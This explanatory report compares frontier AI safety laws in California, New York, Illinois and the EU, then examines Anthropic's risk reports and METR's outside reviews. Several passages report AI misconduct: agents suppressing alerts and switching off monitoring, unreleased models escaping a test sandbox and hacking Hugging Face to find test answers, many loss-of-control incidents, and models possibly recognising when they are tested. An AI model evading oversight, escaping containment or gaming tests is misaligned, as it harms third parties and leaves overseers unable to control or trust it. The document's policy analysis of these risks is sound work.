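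### How the four regimes compare

California's law, SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, meaning those whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act use the same two thresholds. New York's governor signed RAISE in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original text with one that closely follows California's.

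The European Union's AI Act covers companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. Its strictest duties apply to models "with systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from an AI model. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A separate, voluntary Code of Practice sets out how developers can comply. Developers that don't sign it must show in another way that they meet the Act's requirements.

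| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025; Commission can enforce since August 2, 2026 |
| Developers covered | Over 10²⁶ calculations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | Providers of general-purpose models; strictest duties generally above 10²⁵ calculations |
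| Report at release | Public, with summaries of risk assessments | Same | Same, with machine-readable summaries | Report on the model to the EU's AI Office |
| Regular reports | Summaries of internal-deployment risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Same, but the state must agree to another schedule | Same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Under the Code, updates on the most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions |
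| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same as New York | Under the Code, 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives confidential reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency; incident reports also go to the attorney general | AI Office, part of the European Commission |
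| What the public sees | Framework and release reports, with redactions | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Under the Code, summaries where they help to assess or reduce risk |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Fines in the EU and California differ much more than the duties do. A company with $20 billion in annual sales could face a European fine of up to $600 million, but no more than $1 million for a single violation in California. In the earlier invented example, where repairing a model's safeguards cost $40 million, a $1 million fine would hardly have affected the decision. The European Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and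 fine providers 3%* (2026). That could cost a developer far more than a fine.

In each of the three states, only the attorney general can bring a case. PolicyRisk notes that New York's act does not let private citizens sue, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the Illinois attorney general's power as exclusive.

### Could federal law override the states?

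Politicians in Washington have tried to limit state AI laws in two ways. A provision proposed for the annual defence bill would have overridden state laws on AI risks. Thirty-six state attorneys general opposed it in a letter to Congress, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). President Trump also signed an executive order on December 11, 2025. It directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

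An executive order cannot override a state law. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. New York's governor signed RAISE eight days after the order, and Illinois followed in July 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect created a national framework without federal action.

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. California's Office of Emergency Services can also let developers report incidents under a federal rule instead, if that rule is at least roughly as strict.

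### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 is mainly about "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and significant risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk counts only if the model contributes by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

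A large developer has to publish a safety framework covering ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, what the developer does when a model reaches one, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of internal deployment. The developer sets the thresholds itself. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill only required developers to explain their approach to catastrophic risk and did not prescribe particular standards.

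But the developer must then follow its own framework or face a fine, so a promise that used to be voluntary becomes legally binding. It must review the framework at least once a year and can change it at any time, as long as it publishes any significant change, with a justification, within 30 days.

Frontier developers must publish a report on each new or substantially modified model by the time they make it available to anyone else for a purpose other than development or testing. All of them must give basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as this report. The duty doesn't cover models that developers keep to themselves, so Anthropic's "Model 2" would not need a public report.

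Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal deployment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. A developer can therefore report less by assessing less, a problem with compulsory disclosure that Polinsky and Shavell described. SB 53 limits this somewhat, because developers must explain in their frameworks how they assess the risks of internal deployment, and must follow those frameworks. Maheshwari and colleagues have proposed a common format for these reports that would satisfy California, New York and the European Code.

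Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that significantly increases catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

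The developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

The public cannot obtain these incident reports or the summaries on internal deployment through records requests. Officials can pass incident reports to the legislature and the governor, though CalMatters (2025) notes that they may redact them first.

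SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general. Large developers must set up an anonymous internal channel for such concerns and share them with their directors at least every quarter. These protections may matter as much as the formal reports, because an employee can tell the state about something the company left out.

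### What the state's annual report will leave out

From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an annual report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. It must combine the information and remove the companies' names. SB 53 does not require the office to report on what it learns from the summaries on internal deployment, even though those summaries are the closest thing in California law to a periodic risk report.

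When only a few companies report, combining their figures removes a lot of information about each one. Suppose developer A reports four incidents in the first year, and B and C report one each. In the second year, A and B report one each, and C reports four. The published total is six in both years, even though A reported far fewer incidents in the second year and C far more. The totals therefore cannot show whether a warning changed either company's conduct. Even the separate figures could mislead, since C may have begun to look harder for problems.

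Removing company names from the state's report may not hide which companies it describes. In early October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. If the state's report described an incident like that, many readers would guess which company it involved. To prevent this, the office might have to leave out the date, the kind of model and what went wrong, but other developers would need those details to check their own systems. A central bank can publish useful information by combining data from hundreds of banks, but California would have data from only a handful of developers.

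New York and Illinois give their offices more freedom. Each office's annual report must also include any information the office considers relevant to frontier model safety and any changes to the law it recommends. An ambitious office could use this freedom to write something closer to a financial stability report. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

### An early dispute over a developer's own words

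The first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. A watchdog called the Midas Project accused the company of skipping safeguards that its own framework required for such a model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research.

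OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the extra safeguards applied only if a model could also work independently over long periods, an ability GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown in tests. It acknowledged that its framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure this kind of independence. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

The dispute exposes a weakness in making companies follow rules they write themselves. A precise commitment is easier to enforce, so the law gives developers a reason to write vague ones. A court could still decide that a developer's reading of an ambiguous commitment was unreasonable, but the developer can avoid that risk by promising less.

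### The hack that fell outside the law

In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped from an isolated environment during a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to California's later complaint, summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 AI agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days. The agents gained access to five customer datasets. Hugging Face concluded that they had been looking for the answers to the test.

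Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state considered the hack below SB 53's reporting threshold. There were no reports of deaths or injuries, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. The only category that might have applied was deception to get around controls, which would have required the models to deceive OpenAI and significantly increase catastrophic risk. Lawyers could also have argued over whether the exception for tests applied.

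OpenAI disclosed the hack anyway, on July 21. In August, OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training or testing. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI wanted developers to monitor these models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, blamed the gap on Governor Gavin Newsom's earlier veto of a broader bill.

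Two months before the hack, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, had argued for a narrow definition of an incident. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warned that broad definitions would produce so many reports that officials could miss the serious ones. The Forum preferred to leave near misses to voluntary exchanges between companies, and feared that companies would share less if doing so could trigger a legal duty to report.

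The worry about voluntary sharing is reasonable, but the worry about volume is less convincing because there are so few developers. An office could read a few hundred short reports a year, and could set a lower reporting threshold for attacks on other organisations without asking for every failed test. The European Code already does something similar, giving its signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, whether or not anyone is hurt.

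### Investigations and lawsuits up to December 2026

Officials have so far responded to the hack mostly with investigations and older laws. A coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed the company at the end of the month (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

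On November 16, Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled the public about its safety practices and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards. The complaint relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights shared by a whole community. The state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

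The gap shows how much more an official may learn by asking questions a company is legally required to answer than by reading what it volunteers. The gap does not by itself show that OpenAI deceived anyone, since some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial.

Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law are even smaller than under SB 53, at $2,500 per violation for each of the two OpenAI entities that California is suing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the total would be $400,000, although it could count violations differently. The more serious threats to OpenAI are a court order to change how it tests its models and the loss of any profits from unlawful practices. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson responded that the lawsuit seemed to single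 the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. The spokesperson also pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published since the hack.

European officials have moved more slowly but have greater powers. By mid-October, the European Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act exempts research and so does not cover accidents that happen while a developer tests an unreleased model. If they are right, European law has much the same gap as California's.

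No developer appears to have paid a penalty under any of the four regimes by early December 2026. People outside government can't easily tell how well the confidential reporting is working, because California has not made public how many incident reports it has received. The state's first annual report may at least give a total.

### "Trust but verify"

Supporters of SB 53 see it as a way to learn enough about frontier AI to write better laws later. Singer, Bateman and colleagues make this case in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They start from the concern that governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act before they understand a fast-changing technology, but that people may be exposed to serious harm while governments wait for better evidence.

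*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which helped shape SB 53, recommends trusting developers to design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, but requiring them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Government bodies then check the companies' claims. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly concludes that compulsory transparency is the right first step when the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

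Singer and colleagues think SB 53 is insufficient. They want California to ensure that the government learns of serious incidents, build its capacity to evaluate models, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. One of the writers has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services, another to Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group to OpenAI. All three organisations have a stake in the law.

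Critics object that laws like SB 53 require developers to disclose their plans more than to be safe. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said the law requires little more than adopting a safety plan of one's choice and being honest about it. A developer could publish a weak framework, follow it and comply fully. Supporters can reply that customers, rivals and legislators could at least see that the framework is weak, though this helps only if one of them reacts.

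The law also provides for less verification than the slogan suggests. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that it includes no systematic way to check whether companies comply. Enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers or the attorney general suspecting a violation. The Hugging Face case fits this description fairly well, since the state began its formal investigation only after OpenAI had announced the hack.

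Illinois goes furthest towards filling this gap. It is the first state to require annual independent audits, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors can see unredacted documents and must have no financial interest in the developer. The developer pays them but cannot make payment depend on the result. Auditors will check whether the developer has kept to its own framework and whether its internal controls work, but they do not have to judge whether the framework is strict enough. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The first audits are not due until 2028.

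## What do developers' own risk reports contain, and who checks them?

Anthropic's Risk Reports explain how several kinds of catastrophe could happen, what the company knows about its models, what safeguards it has, and how much risk it thinks remains. They appear to be the most detailed regular reports any frontier developer publishes about itself. Their main outside reviewer is the non-profit METR, which has so far agreed with Anthropic that the risks it reviewed were low. But METR found the published evidence for one February rating inadequate, and it thinks Anthropic's models may have crossed one of the company's own warning thresholds by July.

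### What Anthropic has promised to publish

The reports began as a trial run in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). It put the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that lead to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible", and it appeared with an internal review and another by METR. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) committed the company to regular risk reports. The company had amended the policy four times by July.

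Under version 3.4, each report covers every model that is publicly available on a chosen date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. It also covers a model that only staff use if Anthropic decides it poses much greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any model in an earlier report. Version 3.0 was broader, because a greater risk of helping with chemical or biological weapons could also bring an internal model into the report.

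Anthropic commits to including the following every three to six months:

- the threats it assesses and why it chose them;
- test results and other evidence about what each model can do and tends to do;
- its safeguards, and how well they work;
- the risk that remains from each threat, and overall;
- changes since the last report, including safeguards it dropped, models it started using internally and goals it missed.

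The last item resembles the British rule that requires the Bank of England's committee to assess its own earlier actions. Anthropic also says it will either keep to the safeguards it described or report the change.

Staff with relevant expertise draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then approve the report and decide whether the company's plans can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that appoints some of the directors, normally see the report only afterwards.

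Anthropic's leaders have to approve its risk report themselves in one situation, which is when the company concludes that AI systems like its own impose a high risk on the world but continues partly because its rivals would impose that risk anyway. Anthropic would not have to stop, but it would have to publish what it knows about its rivals' safeguards, the benefits of continuing, and what it had done to warn the public and press for regulation. This is close to the "act or explain" duty that European governments face, except that Anthropic's own leaders decide whether the explanation is good enough.

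Outside review is required only if a report meets two conditions. The report must cover a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. The public version must also leave out so much that an outside researcher could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether the first condition is met, and its officers, board or trust decide on the second. Since version 3.2, the trust can also demand a review at any time, and it must approve the reviewers.

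### How Anthropic reached one "very low"

In February, Anthropic rated four risks. It called the risk from automated research "very low". It called the risks of sabotage by its own models and of help with known types of chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It called the risk of help with new types of these weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty.

The rating for automated research is the easiest to follow because METR examined it in detail. The threat is that models could do research fast enough to suddenly speed up a whole technical field. Even if people kept control of the models, that could upset the balance of power between countries. AI research is the field that matters most, because faster progress there would bring the other dangers sooner.

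The evidence concerned Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model. It could carry out long software tasks to a high standard, but Anthropic thought it was far from able to automate research. The safeguards were limited to continued monitoring for research ability and dangerous goals. Monitoring does little to contain an ability, so the rating depended almost entirely on the claim that the model could not yet automate research.

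METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reconstructs the argument roughly like this:

1. Opus 4.6 cannot easily replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
2. It therefore cannot automate AI research.
3. AI research is an early proxy for other fields, so it cannot automate those either.
4. The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is therefore very low.

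Most of Anthropic's tests of this ability had become too easy for the models, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees for the first step. Before the report, Anthropic (2026) had already written that ruling out this threshold was getting harder and needed "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

### What was wrong with the survey

The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 45%, so even a unanimous result could not have shown that the chance was very low.

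Five of the 16 did not choose that answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not follow up in the same way with those whose answers were reassuring, so it would have missed any employees who had misread the question in the other direction. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, but it had only summaries of the conversations.

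The survey's wording may also have influenced employees' answers. Employees could see from the title and opening line that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether a stricter safety level applied, and the questions in its most important table were about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

METR (2026) also found a miscount in Anthropic's original report. Anthropic had written that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had not directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and published a second version of its review that assumed the correction.

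The later steps also had gaps. Showing that a model can't do everything is not enough, because AI progress could speed up dramatically even if people still chose the direction of research and models did the rest. Anthropic also hadn't argued for its assumption that AI research would be automated before fields such as weapons research. METR thought the assumption was probably right but wanted a case for it.

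METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It had tested the model itself, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on what Anthropic had published. Readers in February, without those months of public use to go on, had less reason for confidence than the rating suggested.

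### A new threshold, and doubts about whether models had crossed it

By August, Anthropic was less confident than before but still judged that its models had not crossed the threshold, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

The threshold had changed. Version 3.0 defined it as a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. An April amendment clarified that this meant AI progress as a whole, since doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress. Anthropic later gave an example. If developers use three times as much computing power in a normal year and their methods become three times as efficient, the combined gain is 3 × 3, or 9 times. Two such years give 9 × 9, or 81 times, so the rate has doubled if developers gain that much in a single year.

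In July, Anthropic added that models would not cross the threshold if the overall pace of progress was steady or falling, even though AI tools could be making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. For example, suppose progress would have slowed to a factor of 3 a year without AI tools, and the tools bring it back up to a factor of 9. The tools have doubled the rate, since one year now brings as much progress as two years would have without them. But the pace is the same as in a normal year, so the models have not crossed the threshold.

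Anthropic says it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and that a steady trend may well stay steady. It also admits that the threshold has been hard to define. But in the example, the company would depend on its models for half of its progress, and the slowdown that hides their contribution might not last. The definition also matters because crossing the threshold is one of the two conditions for compulsory outside review.

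METR returned to the subject in November with much better access, including a private version of the August report and a large amount of unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on July 15 was low. Unlike Anthropic, however, METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

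### The argument about misalignment

The August report is 186 pages long. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and the report's argument about that risk is far more elaborate than the February argument about research. It consists of eight claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that the misalignment it knows about would do little expected harm, and that its safeguards would probably stop most of the rest.

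One of Anthropic's claims is that its models are "very unlikely" to be severely misaligned in everything they do without anyone having noticed. As evidence, it cites its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how it trained these models, and tests of their behaviour. It says each of these alone shows at most that the problem is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and it reaches the stronger conclusion by combining all four.

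That is legitimate if the four arguments can fail separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader starts with even odds of hidden misalignment and that each argument divides those odds by three. Together, the four reduce the odds to 1 to 81, or a probability of about 1%. But if the models recognise when they are being tested, their good results may mean little, and the good record of earlier models may be misleading for the same reason. The other two arguments alone would reduce the odds only to 1 to 9, or a probability of 10%. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its analysis.

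The report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. Claude may catch mistakes, but it is hardly an independent judge of whether Claude models are trustworthy.

METR staff reviewed this part of the report too. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review relatively lightweight, since they worked only from the company's internal version of the report. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that METR had questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

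### What OpenAI and Google publish

OpenAI and Google mostly report when they release a model. OpenAI publishes a system card with each major model, and in 2025 it also launched a web page of safety test results that it said it would update periodically. Google publishes model cards and, for some of its most capable models, a separate report comparing them with the thresholds in its safety framework. Google has sometimes published late. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro was in public use for about three weeks before its model card appeared.

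These documents can contain as much test data as Anthropic's. But neither company appears to publish a regular account of the risks from all its activities, including the models it keeps for internal use. Officials will receive some of this information in confidence under state laws.

### Promises replaced by reports

Anthropic introduced Risk Reports in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the same version, it dropped its best-known promise, which was not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

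Anthropic describes this as a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who had helped write the pilot report, publicly defended the change.

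The new policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on competitors. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it cannot yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained and has clear evidence that it is well ahead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make such an argument and its own safeguards are worse than theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race against at least one careless rival, which Anthropic considers likely. In that situation the policy allows a pause but doesn't require one, and Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

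Public goals fill some of the gap. Anthropic publishes non-binding goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades itself on them. One goal, set in February, was to become at least as good by January 2027 at finding ways around its own weapons filters as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met this goal in October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. A goal this specific is much easier to check than a promise of "adequate" safeguards, though Anthropic carried out the comparison itself.

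Critics worried more about the broken promise than about the new reports. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. But he later welcomed the August Risk Report, writing as thezvi.

The argument resumed in October, when Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed the new policy among the things that made him doubt what Anthropic stood for. He also objected that the company's separate "frontier compliance framework" contained no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anthropic uses documents like this to comply with laws such as California's, so the promises that officials can most easily enforce may be weaker than those in its better-known policy.

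According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that both changes were necessary for flexibility. Amodei argued that the company could raise standards across the industry much more effectively from the frontier, and pointed to sacrifices it had made for safety, including strict biological safeguards and support for California's law. Such sacrifices are some evidence of good intentions, but outsiders can't infer from them what Anthropic will do when a report is alarming and a rival is close behind, which the old promise was supposed to settle.

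GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, takes a position between the two sides in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thinks being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments that Anthropic would not follow in practice. It values the new reports but notes that they still depend largely on what Anthropic says about itself. It hopes other developers will copy the reports but fears they will copy only the weaker commitments.

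GovAI's first point is persuasive. A promise to stop would have given people false confidence if Anthropic had abandoned it at the first serious test, and Anthropic gave notice before that test came. But the old policy required action after a bad finding, at least on paper. Under the new one, a bad finding leads mainly to more explanation, so pressure to act has to come from the people who read the reports.

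### How good are the frameworks behind the reports?

From the start, most developers promised less in their frameworks than Anthropic did in its policy. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, gave twelve companies' frameworks scores ranging from 8% to 35%.

They marked each document against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria covered how a company finds, measures and reduces risks, and who inside the company is responsible. Almost none of the twelve companies said in numbers how much risk was too much, or how capable a model would have to be before they paused development. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only about half marks.

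The scores apply to what companies wrote down, so a developer could score badly despite careful engineering, or score well with a document nobody followed. A low percentage also partly reflects the choice of standard, since nuclear power and aviation developed theirs over decades and after many accidents. The missing risk limits matter most for the reports. Without a stated limit, a company can change a rating from "very low" to "low" and nobody can tell whether the risk has moved closer to a level the company would refuse to accept.

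### More access, and more redactions

Anthropic has asked for outside reviews more often than its policy requires. Before the reviews of the two Risk Reports came METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which in March found the evidence on Opus 4.6 generally clear, though in some places it wanted more analysis. The terms have varied a good deal:

| Section reviewed | Review published | What the reviewers saw | Anthropic's control over the text |
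|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research, February report | May 2026 | Supplementary documents and answers to questions | Could redact or veto; did neither |
| Misalignment, August report | October 2026 | The internal version of the report only | Could redact or veto; did neither |
| Automated research, August report | November 2026 | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information |

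Both reviews were slow, arriving 67 and 83 days after Anthropic published its report on August 14. Under its policy, Anthropic will ask for comments within 30 days when outside review is compulsory. A company that reports every three to six months needs criticism sooner than that, because it may replace its best model between reports. Journalists also need it sooner, because most will write their stories in the first week.

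Access improved sharply in October, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models had hacked in July. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does.

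But evaluators with more access also see more that they can't publish. Alongside its November review, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a broader study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR stated its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions, and it included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

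Anthropic's reason for withholding the evidence may well be sincere, since publishing methods for speeding up AI research could add to the risks of faster AI research. Withholding it also protects the company's commercial position, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed. METR added that much of the withheld evidence could support more than one interpretation, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both quite uncertain about it. Other experts, who can't see this evidence, might have interpreted it differently.

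### Is METR independent enough?

Readers who cannot see the evidence have to trust the reviewer. Anthropic's policy requires formal reviewers to understand how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead. It also rules out reviewers whose success depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies continuing to work with them. The reviewing organisation, the people who carry out the review and their managers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people and their managers also cannot be related to, in a relationship with or living with anyone who works there.

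In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the legal independence standards for accountants. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

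The last objection is the hardest to answer. When Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September, he compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. But a bank cannot remove a supervisor whose findings it dislikes, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access, and METR would then lose the information that makes its reviews worth reading. Even honest reviewers who want to be invited back may give the company the benefit of the doubt on close questions.

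METR's record of public criticism offers some reassurance. It reported that Anthropic had miscounted its own survey, that the evidence for a rating was inadequate and that a threshold may have gone unnoticed. In both of its reviews of automated research, however, it agreed with the company that the risk was low. The risk may have been low, but the published evidence is too thin to rule out that METR was reluctant to disagree with the company's conclusion. Agreement would be more convincing if it came from several evaluators with separate funding, each able to publish without the company's permission.

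Brundage and colleagues, whose January study found that outsiders could not reliably judge developers' claims, proposed a more formal system of audits. Auditors would get deep and secure access to confidential information, check a company's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with agreed standards. The proposal has four levels of assurance, ranging from an audit of particular systems over a limited time to continuous checking that is meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Readers could then tell how much scrutiny a company had received before a favourable verdict, which is hard when each review has different terms.

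They argue that public transparency alone is not enough for this, because many important details are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies risks from advanced AI, stresses by contrast that evidence has to be public before anybody can verify a claim that rests on it. An audit can establish that a company's figures are right, but outsiders still can't check whether the figures justify the conclusion, and can only count how many experts agree with it.

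Developers could meet part of Cotra's demand by publishing a few well-chosen figures instead of opening all their files. In its first review, METR suggested that Anthropic track the efficiency of its training methods over time and its spending on different parts of AI research. Tracking these figures might reveal an acceleration earlier than a staff survey could. But they closely resemble the "compute or training information" that Anthropic cites as an example of what it considers too commercially sensitive to share.

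## What could a regular report on frontier AI measure?

A regular report could already track the length of task that AI models can complete, how easily users get round the models' safeguards, and how often agents cheat, because outside organisations publish these figures. Incidents and internal use are harder to track because developers hold most of the data. Each of these could serve as an indicator, a quantity measured repeatedly in the same way to show changes in risk. No authority yet requires developers to act when an indicator worsens, but bank regulators have a rule that links an indicator to an action, and it is a useful model.

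### An indicator with a consequence

The rule concerns the countercyclical capital buffer, the extra capital that authorities can require from banks when borrowing grows too fast. The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010), written by an international group of bank supervisors, calculates a suggested buffer in three steps:

1. Divide total borrowing by households and non-financial companies by GDP, the size of the economy.
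2. Subtract the long-run trend of that ratio. The difference is the credit gap.
3. Convert the gap into a buffer, expressed as a percentage of a bank's risk-weighted assets (its loans and investments, with riskier ones counting for more).

The buffer is zero when the gap is below 2 percentage points of GDP and 2.5% when it is 10 points or more. In between, it rises in a straight line:

buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8.

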